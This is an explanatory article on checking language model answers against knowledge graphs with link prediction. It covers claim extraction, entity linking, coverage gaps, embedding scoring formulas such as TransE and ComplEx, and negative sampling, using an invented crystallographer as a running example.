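# Checking language model answers with knowledge-graph link prediction, and what a missing triple shows

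## The idea of checking a model's answers against a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph stores facts about named things and the relations between them. Each fact is a triple of a head entity, a relation and a tail entity, such as (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw). It is called a graph because the entities can be drawn as points and the triples as labelled arrows from head to tail. The format is so simple that an ordinary sentence often needs several triples. *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (Nickel, Murphy and colleagues, 2015) uses five to record that the actor Leonard Nimoy played Spock in *Star Trek*, including one for his profession and one for the film's genre.

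Some knowledge graphs are meant to cover every subject. Freebase, which was built from volunteers' contributions and automatic imports, held about 40 million entities and 637 million facts when Nickel and colleagues tabulated graph sizes in 2015. Wikidata, which volunteers edit, then held 18 million entities and 66 million facts and has grown a great deal since. Other graphs cover a single discipline. DRKG, a biomedical graph for finding new uses for existing drugs, has about 97,000 entities and 5.8 million edges, mostly between drugs, genes and diseases, according to *MedRAGChecker* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026). The facts in such graphs can be very reliable (one estimate put Freebase's accuracy at 99%), but many facts are missing. For example, Freebase had no birthplace for most of the people in it.

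Researchers developed link prediction to fill these gaps. A link-prediction model learns from the triples in a graph and ranks possible triples the graph does not contain by plausibility. *Bringing Light Into the Dark* (Ali, Berrendorf et al., 2020) describes the task as answering queries with one slot empty, such as (Sarah, studied at, ?). Suppose a graph of films lacks the triple that places Obi-Wan Kenobi in *Star Wars*. The triples around Obi-Wan and *Star Wars* resemble those around Spock and *Star Trek*, and a model can use this resemblance to propose the missing link. The usual tool is an embedding model, which represents entities and relations as learned vectors or matrices and computes a plausibility score from them. A higher score means a more plausible triple, but the score is not a probability.

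### The proposal

Language models have a different weakness. They can state falsehoods fluently. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the first author's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. They explain that nothing else about a person reveals their birthday, so a model has either learned it from its training text or has to guess. From this they derive a rough lower bound on errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

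Newer models do better, partly because they decline to answer more often. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a benchmark of factual recall, the lowest hallucination rate is 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon. This rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, so a model can lower it by declining to answer instead of guessing. The highest accuracy on the same questions is 68%, for Claude Fable 5.1, which leaves many questions without a correct answer, and some models still guess at them.

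In an invented example, a user asks a language model about Hedda Lorentsen, a crystallographer who worked in Oslo in the 1950s and is little known outside her field. The answer includes the sentence "She was born in Bergen." As a triple, the claim is (Hedda Lorentsen, born in, Bergen). A knowledge graph has an entry for Lorentsen that lists her profession, her nationality and the university that employed her, but not her birthplace.

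The proposal is to train a link-prediction model on a curated graph, break the language model's answer into triples, score each one and flag those with low scores. Part of the appeal is that the checker does not share the language model's weights, so it need not share the quirk of training that produced "Bergen". Ji and colleagues, who check answers to medical questions, make a similar argument for their own system. Some of its components are small language models trained to judge claims using the verdicts of a larger one, GPT-4.1, and may have inherited its biases. The graph component makes no calls to GPT-4.1, and they call it an external anchor, but they say that it only partially frees the system from those biases. That seems right, and a further reason for caution is that a checker with separate weights may still rely on the same sources as the language model. DBpedia, a graph extracted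 from Wikipedia, repeats facts that also appear in language models' training text, so an error on a Wikipedia page can reach both.

Scoring also takes little computation. TransE, one of the simplest embedding models, needs a little arithmetic on three vectors, and Ali and colleagues name its efficiency on large graphs as a major advantage. Having a language model read evidence is slower and costs more. In the medical system, GPT-4.1 took about 2.1 seconds and cost two cents to judge a single claim. But the small models that replaced it took about 0.3 seconds and cost a twenty-fifth of a cent, which weakens the argument for using the graph just to save time and money.

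The strongest attraction of an embedding model is probably that it can score any combination of entities and relations for which it has learned vectors, whereas a search of the graph finds only recorded facts. If the model has vectors for Lorentsen, Bergen and "born in", it can score the claim that Lorentsen was born in Bergen, even though the graph has no birthplace for her. How useful that score is depends on the data from which the vectors were learned. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2014), in *Knowledge Vault*, point out that if someone deleted every fact about Barack Obama from a graph, a model that had only the graph could not predict where he lives. For a scientist with only three triples, the model has little more information to use.

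### Three checks that are easy to confuse

People often use "checking against a knowledge graph" to describe procedures that differ in what they can check. The simplest is lookup, which means searching the graph for the exact triple. *GOFAI meets Generative AI* (2025) reports a lookup test that compared facts extracted from a language model with Wikidata. Over 95% of the facts agreed once the software had matched the names to the right Wikidata entries. Most of the failures came from matching names, since hundreds of entries can have similar ones. For a few relations, such as who influenced whom, Wikidata recorded too little for the check to work. Lookup can't check Lorentsen's birthplace either.

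Link prediction scores a triple whether or not the graph contains it. A related method in *Computational fact checking from knowledge networks* (Ciampaglia, Shiralkar et al., 2015) does the same, rating each statement by the shortest path between its subject and object in a graph of 3 million entities built from Wikipedia, and penalizing paths through very general entities such as "United States". The researchers then tried to infer the party of each member of the US Congress from the member's closeness to various ideologies in the graph. Classifiers that used only direct edges did slightly better than chance. With indirect paths, the best classifier matched a standard method based on voting records.

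A further test removed the triples that recorded the true answers, so a lookup would have failed every time. True statements still outscored false ones at least 95% of the time in three of four subject areas, and 61% of the time in the fourth. The false statements were often easy to reject, because the test paired every subject with every object and produced statements like "Rome is the capital of India". Unlike embedding models, the method also ignores the relation, so a short path from Lorentsen to Bergen would support the claim that she was born there exactly as much as the claim that she died there.

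The third procedure does not need a graph. A search retrieves passages of text, and a language model judges whether they support the claim. Adam and Kliegr (2024), in *Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs*, tested this on 1,719 true biomedical statements and the same number of false ones. Of the statements the method accepted, 88% were true (precision), but it accepted only 44% of the true ones (recall). Its advantage over a plausibility score is that a person can read the passages and dispute them.

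A score can be hard to distinguish from evidence. *Bridging Structure and Semantics* (Cui, 2026) describes a system in which a language model writes a sentence expressing each triple, and a classifier then judges the triple and the sentence together. Cui points out that the sentence does not corroborate the triple, since a model generated it from that same triple, although it looks like something a search might have found.

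The argument for combining a text check with a graph check is that they can fail on different claims. Ji and colleagues give the example of the claim that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections, which is false because of the risk of Reye's syndrome. The passages their system retrieved did not mention the syndrome, and the text checker assigned a probability of 0.93 that they supported the claim. The graph check returned 0.05. Combining the two gave 0.18, and the system rejected the claim. The combination worked here, but one example chosen for illustration is little evidence of how often it works.

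### When the triple is missing

Whether a missing triple counts against a claim depends on the convention used to interpret the graph. Under the closed-world assumption, every missing triple is false. The sample graph in Nickel and colleagues has no "starred in" triple linking Leonard Nimoy to *Star Wars*, so under this assumption he was not in the film. Under the open-world assumption, a missing triple may be true or false, so Nimoy may or may not have been in the film.

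Nickel and colleagues call the open-world assumption the more cautious one and think it is justified because graphs are so incomplete. A film's entry may list only its main actors, for example. If a checker simply looks up the claim about Lorentsen, its verdict depends on which assumption it uses. Under the closed-world assumption, it rejects the claim, but it would also reject the claim that she was born in Oslo, in Trondheim or anywhere else, and one of those rejected claims is true. Under the open-world assumption, the verdict is undetermined because the graph does not settle the claim, which is accurate but doesn't help the user much.

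Link prediction seems to avoid this choice by giving the missing triples different scores. For a Norwegian scientist, Bergen might score well above Buenos Aires as a birthplace, but it is much less clear that her profession, nationality or employer could separate Bergen from Trondheim. Kalai and colleagues' argument about birthdays partly applies here. A birthplace is easier to guess than a birthday, but it is still largely arbitrary, and an arbitrary fact is as hard for the checker to infer as for the language model.

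### From Knowledge Vault to language models

Researchers were using related facts in a knowledge graph to identify doubtful claims before the current language models existed. Knowledge Vault was a Google project to build an enormous knowledge graph by extracting triples automatically from the web. The extraction software made many mistakes, and web pages also contain errors, so Dong and colleagues trained link-prediction models on Freebase and combined the models' scores with the evidence from the pages. They imagine a page that says Barack Obama was born in Kenya. Even if Freebase lacked his birthplace, it would record that he had been US President, and from that a model could infer that he was unlikely to have been born in Kenya.

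The extractors produced about 1.6 billion candidate triples. About 100 million of these reached a probability of 0.9 based on the web pages alone. Adding the graph-based scores raised that number to 271 million, about a third of which were not yet in Freebase.

In one of Dong and colleagues' examples, the web evidence that Barry Richter, a hockey player, had attended the University of Wisconsin-Madison was indirect, and the extractors gave the claim a probability of 0.14. Freebase recorded that Richter was born and raised in Madison. Because people often study in the city where they grew up, the combined probability rose to 0.61. The graph supplied a generalisation about people like Richter, not a fact about his education. It is reasonable to add that generalisation to a judgement that also draws on two newspaper-style sentences, but it would be a much weaker basis for a verdict by itself.

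Later work relied more on the graph. In *Content Based Fake News Detection Using Knowledge Graphs*, Pan, Pavlova and colleagues (2018) believed they were the first to use knowledge-graph embeddings to detect fake news. They extracted triples from articles about the 2016 US election and classified each article by how badly its triples fitted a TransE model. They wanted a score rather than a lookup because DBpedia could contain both entities in a triple but not the relation, as with a triple about Anthony Weiner, a former congressman, cooperating with the FBI. Some versions of the method reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of over 0.80. However, the true articles all came from three British news organisations and the fake ones from an existing collection, so a classifier could have improved its score by distinguishing the sources. The method also classified whole articles,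 so the results are weaker evidence of how well it would check a single claim.

Ji and colleagues check a language model's answer claim by claim, and gaps in the graph can cause errors. They report that their system marked a correct claim about ibuprofen's effects on the stomach and gut as contradicted because the graph lacked the relevant pair of entities. With a broader graph, the system accepted the same claim.

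Language models also produce triples about real entities that knowledge graphs lack. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) describes a collection of 38 million triples drawn from a language model. Many of its entities had no entry in Wikidata, but when the researchers checked a sample of these against the web, the large majority were real. A checker that assumed the model had invented any entity missing from Wikidata would have been wrong about most of the sample.

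Cui warns that a classifier's score is not by itself a calibrated probability of truth, and that absence from a graph does not establish falsehood. Scores and missing triples may still carry some information, and a checker needs to know how much. For example, if (Hedda Lorentsen, born in, Bergen) gets a low score or is missing from the graph, the checker needs to know how strongly, if at all, each of these indicates that the claim is false.

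## Turning an answer into triples that can be scored

A low plausibility score counts against a claim only if the checker scored the right triple. An embedding model accepts only entities and relations from the graph it was trained on, so software has to translate the answer's sentences into those terms. The software splits the answer into atomic claims, which state one fact each, and writes each claim as a head, a relation and a tail. It then links the head and tail to entities in the graph and maps the relation to one of the graph's relations.

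### The four steps on a short answer

Suppose the full answer about Hedda Lorentsen reads: "Hedda Lorentsen was a Norwegian crystallographer who worked at the University of Oslo from 1951 to 1958. She was born in Bergen." If nothing goes wrong, the steps produce the following.

| Atomic claim | Triple in the answer's words | Triple in the graph's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Hedda Lorentsen was Norwegian. | (Hedda Lorentsen, was, Norwegian) | (Hedda Lorentsen, nationality, Norway) |
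| Hedda Lorentsen was a crystallographer. | (Hedda Lorentsen, was a, crystallographer) | (Hedda Lorentsen, profession, crystallographer) |
| Hedda Lorentsen worked at the University of Oslo from 1951 to 1958. | (Hedda Lorentsen, worked at, University of Oslo) | (Hedda Lorentsen, employer, University of Oslo) |
| Hedda Lorentsen was born in Bergen. | (Hedda Lorentsen, was born in, Bergen) | (Hedda Lorentsen, born in, Bergen in Norway) |

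Splitting includes replacing a pronoun such as "She" with a name, since the checker will treat each claim separately. Pommeret, Gerald and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Atomic Propositions Help Weak Extractors*, give the rule that a sentence can be split only into claims that follow from it. "The cat and the dog are in the kitchen" can therefore become two claims, but "The cat or the dog is in the kitchen" has to stay whole. Some sentences, such as opinions, contain nothing to check. Dolci, Jovanovik and Hose (2026), in *Towards LLM-KG Symbiosis for Reducing Factual Hallucinations*, give the example "Microwaves are the best kitchen appliance".

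Most recent systems use a language model to split the answer into triples. Ji and colleagues inspected 50 sets of claims that small models had extracted from medical answers. In 12 sets the model had split one fact into redundant claims, in 8 it had merged several facts, and in 3 it had added a claim that the answer did not contain. They regard merging as fairly harmless because their text checker can still handle a merged claim. Merging is more of a problem for an embedding model. One merged triple had the tail "GI bleeding and is contraindicated in renal failure", and no graph has an entity by that name.

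*Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) compares automatic splitting of sentences into facts with facts that people wrote out for 635 sentences. The best setup, using Gemini 3 Pro, reached an F1 score of 81.8. The remaining 18 points are not an error rate, because the score measures shared words and a correct claim loses points if it is worded differently.

Linking can go wrong because many names are ambiguous, such as Bergen, which is also a town in the Netherlands. A typical linker retrieves a shortlist of candidates from the graph and uses the surrounding text to choose one. *Select, Don't Train* (Polat, Daza and colleagues, 2026) tested several retrievers, with language models making the final choice. The best combination had an average F1 score of 88.5 across nine test sets. It scored 97.8 on rare but unambiguous names, and 83.8 on names that the intended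 entity shares with a more famous one. In several football reports, the language model linked "England" to the country even though the national team was on the shortlist.

Linkers do worse on specialist material. *LELA* (Haffoudhi, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026) describes a linker that needs no subject-specific training. On wikis about subjects such as Lego and *Star Trek*, it chose correctly 83% of the time when the right entry was on the shortlist. But the shortlist contained the right entry for only 68% of the names, so the success rate over all names was probably below 60%. On a catalogue of job skills, different versions of the system correctly linked 40% to 44% of the phrases that had an entry.

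The last step is to map the wording to a relation. *Wikontic* (Chepurova, Bulatov and colleagues, 2025) does this for 2,464 Wikidata relations. A language model first assigns a type to each entity, such as "human" or "film". The system then lists the relations that Wikidata allows between those types and ranks them by similarity to the original wording, and the language model picks one. The system also considers the reverse direction, because a text may have (Christopher Nolan, directed, *Inception*) where the graph has a "director" relation from the film to Nolan. Types rule out many mistakes, but a person and a city can be joined by "born in", "died in" or "lived in", so the choice between these depends on the wording alone.

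Pommeret and colleagues tested relation extraction with both entities given. A language model with 4 billion parameters found the right relation 76% of the time on average across six European languages, and 68% on a second test set. Splitting the text into atomic claims first lowered these figures to about 66% and 52%, mainly because the even smaller model that did the splitting often dropped one of the entities. Larger models would presumably do better at both splitting and extraction.

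### What does not fit in a triple

The last column of the table omits the dates of Lorentsen's employment. If the answer had given the dates of her work in Oslo as 1951 to 1985, the triple would have been the same, and a checker that supported it would not have detected the wrong date.

*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) measures how often this kind of detail occurs. Its system can attach qualifiers, such as a time or a place, to a triple. It did so for 44% of the facts it extracted from biographies written by ChatGPT and 39% of those from GPT-4's answers on a wider range of topics. Some of these qualifiers could have been separate triples, so the share of facts that need a qualifier is probably lower.

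They also had two language models judge whether extracted facts followed from the original text. When an older system extracted plain triples from biographies, less than 1% failed. On the wider range of topics, 7% to 9% of the older system's triples failed, compared with about 2% for their own system. Biographies seem to suit triples unusually well, so a checker tested only on biographies may look better than it is.

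Quantities are a problem for two reasons. First, a number may be correct only under certain conditions. In Liu and colleagues' example, "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments", the number is correct only for that year and that definition of France. Second, a number is not an entity. An embedding model learns about an entity such as Bergen from all the triples that mention it, but 64.5 million may appear in one triple or in none.

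Triples also have to represent negation, hedges and conditions. Ji and colleagues' extraction prompt puts these in the relation, as in (Drug A, is not recommended for, Condition B) or (Drug A, may cause, Side effect X). This preserves the meaning until the mapping step, which replaces each relation with one from the graph's fixed list. If the list has "causes" but not "may cause", the hedge is lost. Losing a "not" is worse because it reverses the claim. A checker could score the positive triple and invert the result, but a low score would then support the answer even if it was low only because the graph had little information.

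Dropping a condition can turn a false claim into a true triple. In a variant of their aspirin example, Ji and colleagues use the false claim that aspirin is recommended to treat fever in children with viral infections. Without the condition, the claim becomes (aspirin, treats, fever), which is true, and a good embedding model should give it a high score. Dropping a condition can also turn a true claim into a false triple. "Lagos was the capital of Nigeria until 1991" becomes (Lagos, capital of, Nigeria), which is false as a statement about the present.

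A claim that relates more than two things can be false even when every pair in it is true. Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and the prize in Chemistry in 1911. If an answer says that she won the physics prize in 1911, splitting it into pairs produces the claims that she won the physics prize and that she won a Nobel Prize in 1911. Both are true, so a checker that looked only at the pairs would accept the false sentence.

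Qualifiers solve much of this at the extraction stage. For example, Chepurova and colleagues attach the year 2010 to the triple about Nolan and *Inception*. But TransE and other standard embedding models can't take a fourth element. Some link-prediction models accept qualifiers, though they can learn only from those recorded in the graph.

### Coverage and unseen entities

Even a well-formed triple may use entities or a relation that the graph lacks. Coverage is the share of claims whose entities and relation are all in the graph, and it depends on both the graph and the questions. Ji and colleagues found that DRKG, the drug-repurposing graph, contained both entities for 63% of the claims in their medical answers, while BioPortal, a collection of medical vocabularies, contained both entities for 94%. DRKG contained both for 78% of the claims in answers to consumers' health questions, many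 of which concern drugs, but for only 45% when the questions came from research papers.

Finding one of a triple's entities in the graph is much easier than finding both. Ji and colleagues found that DRKG covered 84% of single entities and 51% of entity pairs in one model's answers to the consumer questions. The 51% is an upper limit on the share of triples that can be scored, because the graph must also have a suitable relation.

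Coverage differs from completeness, which is the share of true facts that the graph records. The claim about Lorentsen's birthplace is covered, even though the graph doesn't record the fact.

Coverage matters because an embedding model can score only entities for which it has learned vectors. Training adjusts each entity's vector until the recorded triples about that entity score well. An entity outside the training graph has no learned vector, and giving it a random one would produce a random score. In the usual setup, adding an entity requires adding its triples and training again.

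Newer link-prediction models can avoid this by computing an entity's representation when they need it. Some use a language model to encode the entity's name and description. Others apply general patterns, learned without relying on particular names, to the triples around the entity. Either type can score triples about someone whose entry an editor added yesterday, which is useful for a graph that changes daily.

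They still need some information about the entity. If Lorentsen had no entry, a model that relies on neighbouring triples would have none to use. A model that relies on text could read her description in the answer, but it would then be checking the answer against itself. Text-based models also use a language model and what it learned in training, so they lose some of the independence that made the graph attractive.

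### Tools that produce triples but do not predict links

Several well-known tools also start by turning an answer into triples but then use them differently. GraphEval, developed at Amazon (Sansford, Richardson and colleagues, 2024), has a language model extract the triples. A second model then compares each triple with a text supplied by the user, such as the article the answer was meant to summarise. If any triple appears inconsistent with the text, GraphEval flags the answer. What GraphEval calls a "knowledge graph" is the set of triples from the answer. The tool does not link names to an outside graph or use an embedding model, so its results are not evidence about link prediction.

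GraphEval compares triples with text, so it can keep the answer's own wording and does not need a graph that covers it. Splitting answers into triples also seems to help smaller text checkers. On two sets of news summaries, it raised the average balanced accuracy of three such checkers, for example from 0.62 to 0.72 for one called TRUE. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on wrong and correct items, so guessing gives 0.5.

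A strong language model may check claims better without splitting them into triples. When Liu and colleagues gave one the evidence for short claims, it reached an F1 score of 86 when it read each claim whole and 81 when it first turned the claim into plain triples. An embedding model, however, can only take triples as input.

Other tools use triples differently. *Open Information Extraction for Fact-Checking Large Language Models* (Osmanaj, 2025) extracts triples from both the answer and a reference document and compares the two sets. *Lie to Me* (Kale and Alfeo, 2025) asks the language model that wrote the answer how confident it is in each triple, without consulting any outside source.

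*KEA Explain* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) is closer to a graph checker. It links the names in an answer to Wikidata, retrieves the recorded triples and measures how similar they are to the answer's triples in structure and wording. The comparison also uses entity descriptions, but the system does not predict missing facts. It therefore depends on linking the names successfully. On biographies written by GPT-3, it flagged 98% of the sentences that contained errors, but its balanced accuracy of only 0.523 implies that it also flagged about 94% of the accurate sentences. Haskins and Adams suspect that the false alarms arose partly because the system could not retrieve little-known entities from Wikidata.

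### How errors accumulate

A triple is correct only if every step succeeds. Suppose, with invented rates, that 95% of claims survive splitting and writing, linking succeeds for 90% of those, and relation mapping succeeds for 90% of the rest. Then 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 0.77, so about 77% of claims are correctly formed. If the 90% linking rate applies to each name separately and both need linking, the figure falls to about 69%. Based on the measured rates, these assumptions seem reasonable for well-known entities and generous for specialist ones.

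The multiplication also assumes that errors are independent, which they often are not. All four triples in the table have Lorentsen as their head, so if the linker matches her name to the wrong person, all four are wrong.

Mistakes like these can look like falsehoods in the answer. Suppose Lorentsen was born in the Norwegian Bergen, but the linker chooses the Dutch one. An embedding model would probably give that triple a low score, since most Norwegian scientists in the graph were born in Norway. The score would be sensible for the triple the model received, but the checker would flag a true claim. A wrong link can also hide an error, for instance if a false claim about an obscure person is true of a famous namesake.

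As a precaution, a checker can withhold the score when the link is doubtful. With BioPortal, Ji and colleagues accept a link only if its match score is at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Otherwise they treat the claim as uncovered and rely on the text check. A checker that uses only the graph would return a verdict of undetermined.

Linkers often choose an entity when they should decline. Among the systems that Polat and colleagues allowed to answer "none of the candidates", the top scorer did so only 45% of the time when the right entity was missing from the shortlist. Haffoudhi and colleagues used a skills catalogue that had no entry for many phrases, and versions of their linker identified between 5% and 39% of those phrases as having no entry. In the remaining cases, the linker chose a wrong entity, and an embedding model would have scored the resulting triple like any other.

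## How embedding models score a triple

Once a claim is written as a triple using the graph's entities and relations, an embedding model can score it with simple arithmetic on numbers that represent them. The model learns all of these numbers from the graph's triples, so the score can reflect only what the graph records.

### The graph as an array of zeros and ones

A knowledge graph can be written as a stack of square tables, one for each relation, in which every entity has a row and a column. In the "born in" table, the cell in Marie Curie's row and Warsaw's column holds a 1 because the graph records that triple. Nearly all the other cells hold a 0. The stack is a three-way array, or tensor. A 0 may mean that the triple is false or that it is true but missing from the graph. *TuckER* (Balažević, Allen and Hospedales, 2019) describes link prediction as working out which of these applies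 to each 0.

The array is almost empty. Nickel and colleagues point out that for Freebase, which has 35,000 relations, it has more than 10¹⁹ cells. Recorded facts fill roughly one in 90 billion of them.

Factorisation compresses the array by replacing its cells with a short vector for each entity, some numbers for each relation, and a formula that rebuilds the value of any cell from these. The rebuilt value is the plausibility score. FB15k, a test set taken from Freebase, has 14,951 entities and 1,345 relations, so its array has about 300 billion cells. TransE compresses the graph in the same way, though it is not strictly a factorisation. In *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, Bordes, Usunier and colleagues used 50 numbers for each entity and relation in FB15k, or about 810,000 in all.

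The model can predict missing triples because the compression loses detail. Balažević and colleagues prove that their model could reproduce every cell if each entity's vector had as many numbers as the graph has entities. A model that large could memorise the zeros along with the ones. With only 50 numbers per entity, the model has to give similar vectors to entities with similar triples, so it can give a high value to a cell that held a 0.

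Nickel, Tresp and Kriegel (2011), in *A Three-Way Model for Collective Learning on Multi-Relational Data*, tested whether a model called RESCAL could predict the parties of US presidents and vice presidents. Their array recorded who served with whom and who belonged to which party. They deleted the party of a tenth of the people at a time, setting those cells to zero, and then used RESCAL to rebuild the array. A president and vice president have usually come from the same party, and RESCAL could use this because each person's vector depends on the vectors of the people and parties linked to them. Its ranking of the parties reached an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.78, compared with 0.16 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

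### Five scoring formulas

In the table, **h**, **r** and **t** are the learned vectors of the head, the relation and the tail. Each has d numbers, except that TuckER's relation vectors may have a different length. hₖ is the k-th number in **h**, and Σ means the sum over all positions.

| Model | Plausibility score | What it learns for each relation | Can swapping head and tail change the score? |
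|---|---|---|---|
| RESCAL | **h**ᵀ**Rt** = Σⱼ Σₖ hⱼ Rⱼₖ tₖ | a matrix **R** of d × d numbers | yes |
| DistMult | Σₖ hₖ rₖ tₖ | d numbers | no |
| ComplEx | Re(Σₖ hₖ rₖ conj(tₖ)) | d complex numbers | yes |
| TuckER | Σⱼ Σₖ Σₗ Wⱼₖₗ hⱼ rₖ tₗ | a vector **r**; all relations share **W** | yes |
| TransE | −‖**h** + **r** − **t**‖ | d numbers | yes |

RESCAL multiplies every number in the head's vector by every number in the tail's, and the matrix **R** sets the weight of each product. (The raised T only turns **h** on its side so that the multiplication works.) Nickel and colleagues illustrate this with two features, "good actor" and "prestigious award". The actor Alec Guinness has the vector (0.9, 0.2) and the Academy Award has (0.2, 0.8). The matrix for "received award" has 0.9 for the combination of "good actor" in the head and "prestigious award" in the tail, and 0.1 everywhere else. The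 score is 0.686, of which 0.648 comes from that combination. In a trained model, the features usually have no readable meaning.

If d is 100, the matrix for each relation contains 10,000 numbers. DistMult, which Yang, Yih and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Embedding Entities and Relations for Learning and Inference in Knowledge Bases*, keeps only the diagonal of the matrix. It multiplies each number in **h** by the numbers in the same position in **r** and **t**, then adds the products. If **h** = (2, 1), **r** = (1, 0.5) and **t** = (1, 2), the score is 2 × 1 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 × 2 = 3. With a different tail, (−1, 1), it is 2 × 1 × (−1) + 1 × 0.5 × 1 = −1.5, so the model rates the first tail as more plausible.

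If the head and the original tail are swapped, the score is 1 × 1 × 2 + 2 × 0.5 × 1, which is still 3. The order of multiplication makes no difference, so DistMult always gives "A is the parent of B" and "B is the parent of A" the same score. *Knowledge Base Completion* (2017) calls this symmetry "clearly unrealistic". DistMult still did well on FB15k, which *Analysis of the Impact of Negative Sampling on Link Prediction* (2017) attributes to the test data containing few asymmetric triples.

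DistMult's symmetry matters more to a checker for some claims than for others. It does no harm to (Hedda Lorentsen, born in, Bergen), since no answer will swap the person and the city. But if a language model reverses the buyer and the company it bought, DistMult cannot detect the mistake.

ComplEx fixes this with complex numbers, which have a real part and a part multiplied by i, the square root of −1. In *Complex Embeddings for Simple Link Prediction*, Trouillon, Welbl and colleagues (2016) keep DistMult's formula but replace each number in the tail's vector with its conjugate, which reverses the sign of the i part. The score is the real part (Re) of the result. For example, with one number per vector, let h = 1, r = i and t = i. The conjugate of i is −i, so the score is 1 × i × (−i) = 1. Swapping the head and tail gives h = i and t = 1, and the score becomes i × i × 1 = −1. A relation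 like "parent of" can therefore score high in one direction and low in the other. If a relation's numbers are all real, swapping doesn't change the score, which suits "married to". In a test on an artificial graph of 30 entities with one symmetric and one antisymmetric relation, DistMult predicted only the symmetric one correctly.

TuckER adds a small three-way array, **W**, that all relations share. Balažević and colleagues suggest viewing it as a pool of prototype relation matrices, which each relation's vector combines in different proportions. A relation with few triples can therefore benefit from training on other relations. RESCAL, DistMult and ComplEx are special cases of TuckER. For example, TuckER becomes DistMult if **W** has a 1 wherever all three indices are equal and a 0 everywhere else.

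TransE uses a distance instead of products. It treats a relation as a step through space, and a triple is plausible if the step from the head lands near the tail. With **h** = (1, 2) and **r** = (2, 0), the step lands on (3, 2). A tail at that point scores 0, the highest possible score, and a tail at (3, −1) scores −3.

This geometry fits some relations badly. For "married to", the same step would have to lead from each spouse to the other, which is possible only if the step has zero length. *On Inductive Abilities of Latent Factor Models for Relational Learning* (2017) identifies symmetric relations as difficult for the model. "Born in" has a different problem, because everyone born in Bergen would need the same vector for the step to lead from each of them to Bergen. Ali and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which one head has several tails and training pulls the tails together.

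Scores from different models are not on the same scale. A score of −1.5 might be good for TransE, whose scores never exceed 0, and poor for DistMult.

### Training on recorded triples and synthetic negatives

Training starts from random vectors and repeatedly adjusts them so that recorded triples score higher. If training did only this, the model could succeed by giving every triple a high score, because the graph contains almost no statements marked as false. Training therefore also has to lower the scores of other triples.

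Some false triples break rules about types, such as one in which a person is married to a city. Nickel and colleagues say these are certain to be false but not very informative, since it is easy to learn that people marry people and hard to learn which person someone married. The usual way to make a negative is to replace the head or tail of a recorded triple with another entity. (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw) might become the synthetic negative (Marie Curie, born in, Bergen). Bordes and colleagues drew one such negative at a time for each recorded triple. Moon (2026), in *How Many and How Much?*, gives 128 and 256 as typical numbers now.

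Training adjusts the vectors to reduce a loss function, which measures how far the scores are from the training goal. Three kinds of loss function are common, and they differ in what the final scores mean.

**Margin loss** compares a recorded triple with a negative. If s⁺ and s⁻ are their scores and the required gap is 1, the loss is max(0, 1 + s⁻ − s⁺). In the DistMult example, the scores are 3 and −1.5, a gap of 4.5, so the loss is 0 and training does not change the vectors. If the negative had scored 2.5, the loss would be 0.5. Adding 100 to every score would not change the loss, so margin loss trains the model only to rank triples. Nickel and colleagues consider this an advantage because a negative does not have to be false, only less plausible than the recorded triple.

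**Logistic loss** judges each triple separately. It is log(1 + e⁻ˢ) for a recorded triple with score s and log(1 + eˢ) for a negative. A score of 3 gives a loss of about 0.05 if the triple is recorded and 3.05 if it is a negative. Adding 100 to every score would greatly increase the loss on the negatives. The loss therefore depends on the scores' absolute values as well as their order, with 0 as the dividing line between recorded triples and negatives. People often pass the score through a sigmoid function and read the result as a probability.

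**Softmax loss** converts the scores of all candidate answers to one query, such as (Marie Curie, born in, ?), into shares that add up to 1. The share of a candidate with score s is eˢ divided by the sum of eˢ over all candidates. Two candidates with scores of 3 and −1.5 would get 0.989 and 0.011. Training raises the share of the recorded answer. The size of the gaps between scores matters here as well as their order, but adding 100 to every candidate's score still changes nothing, so the model learns only how the answers to one query compare with each other. The shares add up to 1 even when every candidate is wrong, as when the query asks for the spouse of someone who never married.

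A checker usually has one claim and no alternatives to compare it with, so it needs a threshold for a low score. Margin and softmax losses do not set one, and a score of 2 may mean different things for a birthplace and an employer. Logistic loss does set a common threshold, but it is trained to separate recorded triples from synthetic negatives rather than true triples from false ones.

The loss can also affect how well a formula performs. *Knowledge Base Completion* describes how researchers improved DistMult's results by switching from a margin loss to a softmax loss and adjusting other settings. Ali and colleagues compared 21 models and concluded that performance depends on the combination of formula, loss and training method. Readers can therefore infer fairly little about how a checker's scores behave from the fact that it uses DistMult.

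### True triples among the negatives

Some synthetic negatives are true. Software can discard those that the graph already contains, but it has no way to recognise an unrecorded fact.

This can happen to the claim about Lorentsen, whose birthplace is missing from the graph. Training may take the triple of someone else born in Bergen and happen to replace its head with Lorentsen, producing (Hedda Lorentsen, born in, Bergen). It then lowers the score of the same claim that the checker will have to judge, which is a mistake if she was born there.

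With TuckER's training method, this is certain to happen. The method also reverses each triple, creating a query for people born in Bergen, and scores every entity in the graph as a possible answer. Entities that the graph does not list as born there get the label 0. If the graph records even one person's birth in Bergen, Lorentsen is therefore treated as a wrong answer.

For random corruption, Moon estimates the risk from the number of recorded answers to a query. If d is that number, N is the number of entities and ε is the share of true facts that the graph records, the chance that a random replacement produces a true triple is about

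(1 − ε)/ε × d/(N − d).

Suppose a graph has 15,000 entities and records half of all true facts. For a query with one recorded answer, the chance that a negative is actually true is about 1 in 15,000. For a query with 1,000 recorded answers, such as who was born in London, it is about 1 in 14, so about 18 out of 256 negatives would be true. This estimate assumes that every true fact is equally likely to be in the graph, which is doubtful, since editors probably record more about famous people. It also ignores that a person has only one birthplace.

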